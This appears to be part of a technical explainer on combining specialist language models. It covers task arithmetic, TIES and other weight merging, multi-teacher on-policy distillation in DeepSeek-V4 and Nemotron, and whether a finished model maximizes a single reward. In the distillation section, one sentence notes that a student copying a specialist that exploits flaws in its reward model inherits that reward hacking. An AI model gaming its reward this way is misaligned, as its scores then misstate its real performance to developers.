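A plain average of many specialists keeps only a small part of what each one learned. Task arithmetic, published in 2023, lets developers keep more. They subtract the initial weights from each specialist's weights to get a "task vector", multiply each vector by a chosen coefficient, and add the results to the initial weights. If the coefficients sum to one, this is an ordinary weighted average. If each coefficient is 1, the merged model receives every change in full. That works well if the specialists changed different parameters, but if two specialists each raised the same parameter by 1, it rises by 2 in the merged model. Developers can also subtract a behaviour by giving its task vector a negative coefficient.

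For exact optima, adding the weight changes in full corresponds to multiplying π₀ by both π₁/π₀ and π₂/π₀. The resulting policy is proportional to π₀·exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), which is also the optimum after training on one reward and then the other. The geometric mean of the same two specialists gives each reward only half that strength.

TIES, another method from 2023, tries to reduce conflicts between task vectors:

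1. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, it decides whether the specialists' changes point mostly up or mostly down.
3. It discards the changes that point the other way and averages what remains.

If three specialists changed a parameter by +0.9, +0.5 and −0.2, a plain average would raise it by 0.4, while TIES would ignore the −0.2. TIES treats larger changes as more important, but neither method measures how much each reward depends on a parameter. Rame and colleagues point to a more direct approach: estimating the curvature for every parameter and using it to set the proportions. These estimates are difficult to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

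### Merging public checkpoints

Most tests of merging use specialist models that the researchers trained themselves for clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, 2025) instead used models that other people had published. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found 12 fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, as well as all 12, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

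They cite earlier work that found a merged model can keep much of each specialist's performance in its own domain without exceeding it, including a 2025 report from Cohere, which makes the Command A model. Their own question was whether merging could improve general ability.

Only 25% of the individual fine-tuned models had a higher average score than their base model. Merging them by task arithmetic did much better:

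| Number of models merged | Merges that beat the base model | Mean change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

The last row covers only four merges, one for each base model. TIES gained at most 0.18 points on average, and Model Stock, which pulls dissimilar models back toward their starting point, gained at most 0.13. Two newer methods that reshape the combined changes did worse as the number of models grew, losing 2.4 and 5.4 points with all 12. They also moved the weights much further from the base model, which Hitit and colleagues suggest is why they failed.

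How task arithmetic succeeded is less clear. The paper's formula and settings add each model's weight changes in full, but its discussion describes the method as effectively averaging them and staying close to the base model. If the method does average the changes, the gains may come mostly from cancelling the noise and damage in individual models.

Hitit and colleagues also conclude that task arithmetic usually beats the best individual fine-tuned model, but their figures for this comparison are inconsistent. For one Qwen model, the paper lists the best fine-tuned version at 54.5%, yet reports that 75% of the individual versions beat that score and 25% beat the base model's 55.3%. The comparison with the base models is therefore more reliable.

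None of these merges optimizes a known weighted sum of rewards. The published models came from different developers who used different data and training methods. The researchers judged the merges by an average of benchmark scores that the developers probably hadn't trained on.

### Training models so that they merge well

If single-reward specialists merge badly, developers can instead train each model on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant, and then average the weights. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. In the earlier two-parameter example, a model trained on 60% R₁ and 40% R₂ ends up at about (0.857, 0.069), and one trained on the reverse mixture ends up at about (0.931, 0.143). Their average is (0.894, 0.106), which scores −0.900 on both rewards, almost exactly the best possible score for an equal compromise. Even with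 an 80–20 split, the average scores −0.95, far better than the −2.5 from averaging pure specialists.

The method works in this example because both models are already near the best compromise, so averaging them introduces little error. But similar models offer a narrower range of trade-offs. *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives the proportions for reaching a desired weighting. If one model trains on a 60–40 mixture of the two rewards and the other on a 40–60 mixture, a user who wants 70% of the weight on the first reward needs coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. This is extrapolation, which was less reliable in the results in the previous section. With 80–20 and 20–80 mixtures, the coefficients would be 0.83 and 0.17, which avoids extrapolation.

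The same idea helps in supervised fine-tuning. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on maths and on code, then averaged the weights of the two specialists. As the code specialist's share of the average rose, accuracy on a maths test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no average matched both specialists at once. When they instead trained each model on 70% of one kind of data and 30% of the other, the averages did well on both the maths and code tests over a wide range of proportions.

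They found a different problem when they merged a model trained to answer briefly with one trained to reason at length. Users are supposed to be able to choose between the two modes, but the merged model gave responses of similar length whichever mode the user requested. An average of rewards might not reveal this failure, since a model could do reasonably well in both modes while ignoring the request. Training each model on 70% of one mode and 30% of the other kept the modes distinct.

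Kim and colleagues then turned this into a procedure with several rounds:

1. They train one model for each objective, starting from the same weights.
2. They merge these models in many different proportions and test each merge.
3. The merge with the highest average score becomes the starting point for the next round.
4. For each objective, they find the merge that scores best on it without falling below a threshold on the others, and use its proportions to set the next training mixture.

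The first round uses pure specialists and later rounds use mixtures. The last step relies on the approximation that, when fine-tuning makes only small changes, averaging models in certain proportions gives roughly the same result as training one model on data mixed in those proportions.

The procedure had the highest average score of the methods tested on both the Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Kim and colleagues then reused its mixtures and merging proportions on a much smaller Qwen model without repeating the search. It averaged 37.5% there, compared with 34.1% for an equal merge of specialists and 33.4% for training on an equal mixture of data. However, its maths score was the lowest of the three, at 32.0% against 37.0% for the equal merge. They have not tested the procedure with reinforcement learning.

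### Searching over merge weights

Developers who merge models have to choose the proportions, and trying every combination is impractical when each candidate must be tested on several benchmarks. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a search for a Pareto front. After each test, a statistical model predicts how other proportions would score and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then tests the merge expected to extend the front most.

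They merged a specialist in instruction following with one in maths, and in some runs added a third model for code. They used Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The search used 30% of the questions in each benchmark, and they measured the final results on the other 70% so that the choice of merge did not inflate the scores.

The guided search produced a better front on average than random choices in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gain was small when there was only one proportion to choose and often much larger when there were several. The comparison slightly favoured the guided search because it tested 4 to 18 initial merges before its 100 guided steps, while the random search tested 100 merges in total.

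For some merges, they divided the network's layers into four blocks and searched for a separate proportion for each. This relaxes the restriction to a single proportion. In the two-parameter example, separate proportions for x and y would let the search find (0.9, 0.1), but four blocks give only a little of that freedom in a model with billions of parameters. This method was the best for merging three Llama models, and TIES was the best in the other three settings.

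A search of this kind can only compare the merges it can make. In the two-parameter example, moving along the line from the first specialist to the second always lowers R₁ and raises R₂, so no merge on the line dominates another. A search over a single proportion would return the whole line as its Pareto front, even though models off the line dominate every model on it except the two specialists.

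## Why are separately trained specialists now distilled into one model?

Weight merging takes little compute, but it can lose much of what the specialists learned. Several developers now add a training stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which a student model learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on responses the student writes itself. DeepSeek (2026) used MOPD in DeepSeek-V4 to replace the mixed reinforcement learning stage of an earlier model, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar stage. With MOPD, each team can develop its specialist with its own data, rewards and schedule, and nobody has to balance every reward in one run. It is less clear whether MOPD also produces a better model than mixed training or merging.

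### One training step

Developers first train the specialists, each with its own data and rewards, usually from a shared starting model. MOPD then repeats these steps:

1. The training code picks a prompt from one specialist's domain.
2. The student generates a response.
3. The specialist for that domain, now acting as the teacher, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's response. It generates no text.
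4. The loss at each position is the KL divergence KL(π‖πᵢ) between the student's next-token probabilities π and the teacher's πᵢ.
5. An update lowers the loss, and the updated student generates the next responses.

Researchers call this the reverse KL because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. For example, if the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the loss at that position is 0.5·log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.75) = 0.14.

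The older alternative is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, in which the student never trains on its own mistakes. If each token the student writes has a 1% chance of departing from anything the teacher would write, 63% of its 100-token responses will depart somewhere, and the training data contain no examples of how to continue from there. MOPD trains the student at those points. It also gives more feedback than reinforcement learning, which usually provides one reward for a whole response.

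The loss contains no reward from a verifier or reward model, so rewards affect the student only through the specialists' probabilities. If a specialist is the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty, minimizing KL(π‖πᵢ) over whole responses is equivalent to the specialist's own reinforcement learning problem, by the formula in the first section. If a specialist has learned to exploit flaws in its reward model, a student that matches it perfectly will exploit them too.

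### What happens when the teachers disagree

DeepSeek writes the loss for the whole stage as

L = Σ wᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ),

where the weight wᵢ usually reflects the importance of specialist i. Suppose that all the specialists supervise the student in the same context and that the weights sum to one. Let G be the geometric mean of their distributions with these weights, and let Z be the number that divides it to make the probabilities sum to one. Gathering the logarithms in L gives

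L = KL(π‖G) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when π equals G. As the previous section showed, the mixture G is also the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards when the specialists are exact. Here is an example with two specialists and equal weights.

| Next token | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Student with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 60% |
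| B | 10% | 80% | 40% |

Even this student has a loss of 0.35, because it cannot match both teachers at once. The usual update also treats the text so far as fixed, so it balances the teachers one token at a time and can miss the best whole response, as multi-objective decoding can.

If each prompt instead goes to only one teacher, the student can give A a probability of 90% on the first specialist's prompts and 20% on the second's, which brings the loss to zero on both. The weights wᵢ then matter only because one network answers every kind of prompt, as with the prompt shares in mixed reinforcement learning.

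DeepSeek's description of its training suggests that each task is routed to a particular teacher, although its formula does not include this routing. The student is meant to learn from the specialist relevant to the current task, such as the maths specialist for maths problems. The software sorts the training samples by teacher, so it needs only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. NVIDIA's version of the formula explicitly gives each teacher its own set of prompts.

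With routing, the student learns to imitate models that had different objectives. One of NVIDIA's teachers was rewarded for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing, while another was trained to solve hard problems in mathematics, science and code. During MOPD, each prompt's label determines which teacher the student should imitate, but users' prompts have no labels. If similar prompts appear under both teachers, the student will tend toward a geometric mean of the two, weighted by each teacher's share of those prompts. On prompts unlike any in the training data, the loss does not specify what the student should do.

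The prompt can also contain a deliberate cue, such as the level of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for three levels, with different length penalties, and the final model offers all three. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 7.7% without extended reasoning, 34.5% at high effort and 37.7% at maximum effort. The weight-merged model in the previous section failed to keep such a distinction and gave similar-length answers in both of its modes.

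### One sampled token or the whole vocabulary

Computing the full divergence requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which for DeepSeek-V4 is more than 100,000 numbers at each position. A method that takes less compute uses only the token the student produced. That token's advantage is log πᵢ − log π, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In the earlier example, the first token gets an advantage of −0.69 and the second gets +0.41. Their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.14, the negative of the full loss.

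The sampled-token update has the same gradient on average as the full loss, but it is noisier. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it used the full vocabulary. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. In NVIDIA's preliminary tests, however, matching the full distribution or only the teacher's most likely tokens did not improve on the sampled-token update, and did worse on some agentic tasks. NVIDIA suggests that a teacher's probabilities may be unreliable in text the teacher would rarely write, and that matching all of them copies more of the unreliable values.

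### DeepSeek-V4 and the Nemotron models

DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain by fine-tuning its pre-trained model on specialized data and then applying GRPO with rewards for that domain. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into one student. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights or mixing rewards, but it gives no measurements with that claim.

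NVIDIA kept the mixed stage and added MOPD after it. It first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning in all environments together. Each batch contained 512 prompts, which would be only about 34 per kind of task if spread evenly over 15 kinds, and NVIDIA found the domains harder to balance as it added environments. It therefore trained more than ten specialists and used MOPD to transfer their gains to the model from the mixed stage.

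It did this in two rounds. For the second, it trained new teachers from the first round's student and reused some of the old ones. The model from the mixed stage also served as a teacher for areas that no specialist covered. The table below compares scores before MOPD, after both rounds, and for the specialist in each area. The last column is the share of the specialist's lead that the student gained.

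| Benchmark | Before | After | Specialist | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Non-hallucination rate | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
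| HLE, without tools | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On Terminal Bench, the student scored higher than the teacher it learned from. NVIDIA attributes this to the other teachers, because the student did especially well on data science tasks, which resemble some of the office work. A student can therefore exceed a specialist on a benchmark even though it is trained only to imitate.

The specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super covered video reasoning and tracking, the use of visual tools, and alignment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes three stages of training that used other models' probabilities as targets. NVIDIA first trained the base model for a trillion tokens to match the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra base model. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it distilled the specialists into the model through MOPD. It then trained the compressed version of the model to match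 the uncompressed one.

### Approaches that the student rarely tries

The student gets feedback only on responses it produces. Suppose the teacher solves a problem with an approach the student would take once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 1,024 responses, the size NVIDIA used, would have only a 10% chance of including that approach, even if the approach suited every prompt in the batch. At best, the teacher's probabilities can push the student toward the approach one token at a time.

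The gain on HLE was small, and NVIDIA says the likely reason is that the teacher for general reasoning had trained on a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. The teacher's advantage therefore lay partly in reasoning that the student rarely produced. MOPD worked better for skills such as choosing a tool or declining to answer, where the student already made both good and bad choices and mainly had to change how often it made each one.

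Teachers trained on different data caused a similar problem in other domains. NVIDIA dealt with it by briefly fine-tuning the student on data from the teachers' own training before MOPD began. The student's GDPval score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this warm-up and to 35.3 without it. Its BrowseComp score rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with the warm-up and to 33.0 without it. On HLE, the warm-up made almost no difference (26.7 with it, 26.3 without), so a light warm-up can't replace a specialist's full training.

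### Specialists that have moved far from the student

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in more detail. Their student was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, from which they trained six specialists for instruction following, perception, business tasks that require tools, business understanding, general reasoning and domain reasoning. Each specialist went through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The researchers then tried many ways of combining the six into one model and measured how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered.

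| Model | Average score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct responses | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Six specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100% |

The specialists' average gain is only 3.57 points, so these percentages magnify small differences. The full recipe's lead over IM-MOPD is 17 percentage points in recovery but only 0.62 points in the average score. The difference between plain MOPD and the full recipe is 2.4 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

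Liang and colleagues measured how much two models differed by comparing their 32 most likely next tokens at each position in the student's responses. On average, the student shared 68.8% of these tokens with the general reasoning specialist and 85.5% with the perception specialist. When overlap is low, the student rarely produces the continuations to which the specialist teacher assigns high probability.

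The recipe therefore starts by averaging the weights of the original student and all six specialists equally. This raised the overlap with every specialist, to 75.3% for general reasoning. The average is a poor final model but a better starting point for distillation. The recipe then uses prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original student does not, gives every teacher the same total weight, and adds a frozen copy of the starting average as a seventh teacher. At each position, it compares probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups all other tokens into one extra category.

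Liang and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time and measured recovery before the final refinement stage.

| Change | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4% |
| Use only the sampled token | 72.6% |
| Start from the original student | 71.4% |
| Leave out the frozen copy | 60.8% |
| Weight every token equally | 60.7% |
| Use the forward KL | 44.6% |

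Random prompts led to a lower distillation loss than the selected ones, but a weaker model. The student probably agreed with the specialists on most random prompts already, so a low loss on them means little. Training loss is therefore a bad guide to which checkpoint is best, and Liang and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation score instead.

Weighting every token equally gives more influence to teachers whose domains have long responses. Responses averaged 5,500 tokens for general reasoning prompts and 1,100 for perception prompts, so with equal numbers of prompts the reasoning teacher would have five times the weight of the perception teacher. A larger weight does not guarantee a better result in a teacher's domain. Business tasks that require tools had the largest share of the weight in this run, yet the student's score on them fell from 72.90 to 71.28.

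The frozen copy works somewhat like a KL penalty, but on different prompts. An ordinary KL penalty applies to the same responses as the rest of the loss, so the optimum is a geometric mean of the teacher and the starting model. The frozen copy supervises only prompts that the original student could already answer, so it limits drift on those prompts without directly pulling the student away from the specialists on theirs. The student's divergence from its starting point levelled off at about 0.12 with the frozen copy, but rose above 0.3 and kept growing without it.

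The forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student for giving too little probability to any token the teacher might use. Liang and colleagues found that the forward KL spread the student's probability over more tokens. Their result for the sampled token agrees with DeepSeek's experience and conflicts with NVIDIA's, so the best choice may depend on the tasks and the rest of the training setup.

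After this stage, the student had achieved only 38% of the specialist's gain in general reasoning. The refinement stage averaged the student's weights with that specialist's and ran ten more updates. This raised the share to 92% but lowered scores by about 0.8 points in business understanding and 0.9 in domain reasoning. The only specialists used as teachers during these updates were those for general and domain reasoning, while a frozen copy of the earlier student covered the other domains. The released recipe therefore includes two weight averages, two rounds of distillation with different teachers, and a choice of checkpoint after each round.

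A second test used smaller models and public data, and its five specialists had a much larger average lead over the student, 26.9 points. Plain MOPD did better here, recovering 71.0%, compared with 26.1% for weight averaging. IM-MOPD recovered 94.1% and the full recipe 97.5%. Starting from averaged weights helped in both tests, but the full recipe's advantage over IM-MOPD was small in the second.

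### Mixed training, merging and distillation compared

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, reached a very different conclusion about the need for MOPD. In each of two settings, they used reinforcement learning alone to train three specialists from each of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One setting combined mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other combined three agent tasks: a simulated household, a simulated shop and database queries.

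They compared MOPD with supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' correct responses, with the best of several merging methods, and with mixed reinforcement learning on all domains at once. The table covers all eight combinations of model and setting. Recovery can exceed 100% because a combined model sometimes outscores the specialists. The last column gives the average change on benchmarks outside the specialists' domains.

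| Method | Gain recovered | Change on other benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 92.3–103.5% | −1.1 |
| Weight merging | 77.6–101.8% | −2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.7–99.0% | −3.6 |
| MOPD | 95.9–99.3% | −2.5 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, merging recovered about 99% in both settings, and mixed reinforcement learning recovered slightly more than 100%. Merging was less reliable for smaller models and for the three agent specialists, whose skills overlapped. MOPD did not consistently recover more than supervised fine-tuning, although it used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the specialists' responses for fine-tuning, but developers can reuse those responses in later runs.

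Merging recovered about 99% in this study and at most 42% in the main test of Liang and colleagues, most likely because their specialists were further from the student. They give this explanation themselves, arguing that reinforcement learning in one domain tends to keep a specialist close to its starting model, while large-scale supervised fine-tuning can take it much further. When they moved the student's weights in a straight line toward each specialist's, business understanding improved early, but general reasoning improved little or got worse until the weights were close to the specialist's. An average of seven models is far from each specialist, so it loses most of the gain. NVIDIA's warm-up results also fit this explanation, since bringing the student closer to the teachers made MOPD much more effective.

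Distance explains the merging results better than the supervised fine-tuning results. Xie and colleagues also distilled 8-billion-parameter specialists into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which should make the teachers' behaviour less like the student's. MOPD's recovery fell to 77% in one setting and 73% in the other, but supervised fine-tuning still recovered 93% and 99%. Distance alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why fine-tuning recovered only 10.7% in Liang and colleagues' main test.

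Liang and colleagues' choice of learning rate may be part of the reason. They trained every competing method at one millionth, the rate from their own recipe. Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that fine-tuning and other training on the teachers' responses needed rates about five times as high as MOPD did. On the 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the learning rate shifted fine-tuning's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons with better-tuned fine-tuning, and MOPD or its single-teacher version lost much of its reported lead each time. In one, the published scores were 25.7 for fine-tuning and 31.2 for MOPD, while the new ones were 32.1 and 32.6.

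Merging also has settings to tune. Xie and colleagues chose them on validation data, while Liang and colleagues used a fixed strength for task arithmetic, so part of the gap between their merging results may also come from tuning. Neither team's main experiment varied only the distance between the models.

MOPD may also do less damage outside the specialists' domains when the teachers are very different from the student. In the test with larger teachers, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on other benchmarks by 9.2 and 14.8 points in the two settings, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 points for MOPD. With teachers the same size as the student, the two methods differed much less, by 0.2 and 3.3 points.

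For developers with many specialists, convenience may matter more than a point or two on a benchmark. Changing the training for one domain may mean retuning a whole mixed run, whereas a team with its own specialist can improve it and distil it again. Long agent tasks are still slow with MOPD, and NVIDIA used single turns for most of them during distillation. Developers can also combine separately trained specialists without MOPD. According to Xie and colleagues, the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash did so by supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' responses.

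## Is there always some single reward that the final model maximizes?

Merging, distillation and the choice of a checkpoint all change a model without reference to any one reward. The finished model could still maximize a reward that nobody used in training. Two correct mathematical results suggest that it does, but we can learn much less about a model from them than it seems. The first is that if every mixture of policies is available, any model on the Pareto front maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives. The second is that almost any language model, good or bad, is the exact KL-regularized optimum for some reward.

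### Weights for a model on the Pareto front

Suppose a system flips a fair coin for each prompt to choose which of two policies answers it. Its average score on each objective is halfway between the two policies' averages, and a biased coin can put its combination of scores anywhere on the straight line between theirs. If every such mixture is available, the attainable combinations of average scores form a convex set, a shape that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

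A convex shape has no dents. Through any point on its edge, we can draw a straight line with the entire shape on one side. At a point on the Pareto front, the slope of this line gives a weight for each objective. Neither weight is negative, and no attainable policy has a higher weighted sum. With more than two objectives, a plane replaces the line.

For example, suppose three policies score (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10) on helpfulness and harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 7 and 10(1 − w). The balanced policy has the highest sum for any w between 0.3 and 0.7, so many different weightings favor it. An equal mixture of the first two policies scores (8.5, 3.5), which is also on the Pareto front. It maximizes the weighted sum only at w = 0.7, where it ties with both of the policies it mixes.

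Developers may also choose a model for reasons unrelated to the weights. The three invented release candidates in the section on evaluations scored 90, 86 and 80 on capability, and 94, 96 and 99 on staying within their instructions. All three tie if the second score counts twice as much as the first. At any other weights, the first or the third wins. But a developer who wants the most capable model that scores at least 95% on staying within its instructions picks the middle candidate, without using weights.

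In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a parallel theorem about preferences, which *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates. It assumes that each person in a group, and the group as a whole, judges lotteries by expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member expects the same utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant. This follows because the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities, and mixing two lotteries averages all of these quantities in the same proportions. Only a linear function preserves averages in this way. If the group also never ranks a lottery lower than another when every member finds it at least as good, the weights can all be non-negative.

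Harsanyi's theorem applies to the developers' choices if we replace people with objectives. It then implies that the same weights govern every choice, whereas the convexity argument gives weights for one model at a time. But the theorem assumes that the developers have a utility function, and a developer who uses thresholds may not have one.

### A reward that fits every model

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum also works backwards. Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, and suppose the initial model π₀ does too. Define the reward as

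r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Substituting this into π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) gives π₀(y)·π(y)/π₀(y), which is π(y), so π is the exact optimum for this reward. Any other policy π′ has an objective value of −β·KL(π′‖π), which is below the zero that π achieves.

Language models satisfy the condition because the function that turns logits into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. Each model therefore maximizes the objective for its own reward, whether it is a weight average, a distilled student, or a network with random weights that produces gibberish.

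Suppose π₀ gives responses A and B equal probability, β is 1, and the final model gives A 90%. The formula then assigns a reward of 0.59 to A and −1.61 to B. If the final model gave A only 10%, the formula would swap the two rewards, and the model would again be a perfect optimizer. Any behaviour would fit the claim that the model maximizes some single reward, so the claim gives no information about how the model behaves.

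Similar results hold without a KL penalty. Skalse and Abate prove that every deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal for some reward, and they call this version of the problem "rather trivial". In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues also accept that a reward can be chosen to encode any behaviour, although they defend a much larger role for reward.

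Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour, have faced this ambiguity since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work in 2000. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. For example, a model might gain a point when it opens a bracket and lose it when it closes the bracket, or at the end if the bracket is still open.

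Rescaling and shaping the reward are harmless because they don't change the ranking of policies. Other ambiguities matter more. In the maze described in the first section, "reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training behaviour equally well but predict different behaviour once the doors are blue.

Once we fix β and π₀, the reward β·log(π/π₀) is unique up to an added constant for each prompt. But if we choose the pre-trained model as π₀ instead of the fine-tuned one, the same final model maximizes a different reward.

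### When no weighted sum fits

Suppose developers can choose among three models that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another. If the weights sum to one, the third model's weighted score is always 0.4, while at least one of the other models gets 0.5 or more. So no weighted sum selects the third model, even though developers who want to maximize the lower of the two scores would choose it.

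If the developers can also mix models, mixing the first two equally gives scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the third model's scores. This restores the convexity argument, but the developers may not want the mixture. If the scores describe single responses, the mixture completely fails one objective on every response. If a developer instead rewards the lower of the two scores on each response, the third model earns 0.4 and the mixture earns 0. The third model then does maximize a single reward, but that reward is not a weighted sum of the two scores.

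Developers choose from a restricted class, such as the policies that one network can represent. Averaging the weights of two networks does not produce the coin-flip mixture of their responses, so the set of scores that single networks can attain can be nonconvex. A weight-averaged model can also fall below the front, like the dominated midpoint in the section on merging. As the section on combining rewards explained, a dominated model cannot maximize a weighted sum whose weights are all positive. It can still tie for the maximum if the weight is zero on every objective where it does worse than the model that dominates it.

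We can apply this test to the published scores from the main experiment of Liang and colleagues, described in the previous section. In the table, the consolidated model is their student before the final refinement stage. We calculated the last column from the published scores as an equal mixture of that model and a variant whose final stage used all six specialists as teachers again.

| Capability | Plain MOPD | Consolidated | IM-MOPD | Equal mixture |
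|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 73.37 | 75.47 | 75.09 | 75.33 |
| Perception | 60.68 | 62.20 | 61.41 | 62.12 |
| Business tasks with tools | 69.26 | 74.38 | 73.49 | 74.32 |
| Business understanding | 81.51 | 81.68 | 81.49 | 81.53 |
| General reasoning | 75.87 | 76.76 | 77.57 | 77.68 |
| Domain reasoning | 66.34 | 69.69 | 68.66 | 68.87 |

Plain MOPD scores below the consolidated model on all six capabilities. If we take these scores at face value, plain MOPD does not maximize any positively weighted sum of them over a class of models that includes both. The two models have the same architecture, so the class of all models that architecture can represent includes both.

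Strict domination requires every gap to be real, and the gap in business understanding is only 0.17 points, which could easily be noise. But even if plain MOPD were truly half a point ahead in business understanding, it would have the higher weighted sum only if that capability had more than 84% of the weight. This assumes that the other gaps are as reported and that the other five capabilities share the remaining weight equally. In the second test, on public data, plain MOPD was also behind the consolidated model on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 16.7 points.

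IM-MOPD is a real case of the third option in the earlier example. It is better than the consolidated model at general reasoning, so the consolidated model does not dominate it. But the equal mixture beats IM-MOPD on all six capabilities, so no positive weights select IM-MOPD over both of the models in the mixture. The margin in business understanding is under 0.04 points, so this case is more an illustration than a finding.

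A model can also pass the test by accident. The weight merge that Liang and colleagues made with TIES had the highest score in business understanding, 83.06, and fairly low scores elsewhere. If business understanding gets more than about 63% of the weight and the other five capabilities share the rest equally, the merge has a higher weighted sum than all the other combined models in their main comparison. But TIES uses no reward and no such weights. Saying that the merge maximizes that weighted sum would be accurate for this list of models but misleading about how the merge was made.

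The test gets weaker as we add objectives, because a model is dominated only if another model does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In the extreme case, each possible response has its own objective, and a policy's score on that objective is the probability of the response. The probabilities sum to one, so raising one score always lowers another. Every policy is therefore on the Pareto front and maximizes the equally weighted sum, which is always one. With enough objectives, the claim that a model maximizes some weighted sum becomes as uninformative as the claim that it is optimal for the reward β·log(π/π₀).

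### Can one reward express every goal?

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about a related question, whether any given goal can be expressed as a reward. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, also propose that intelligence arises because it helps an agent maximize a reward. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and deceive rivals who might steal them. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can also represent weighted combinations of conflicting objectives.

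In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that real tasks need a separate reward for each objective. Maximizing a weighted sum misses any solution in a concave part of the Pareto front. An agent that learns about each reward separately can change its trade-off almost immediately when its goals change, whereas an agent that learns only from the total has to relearn. They argue that no single signal could combine an animal's many drives, because it must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours. They also argue that building general AI around a single reward greatly increases the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

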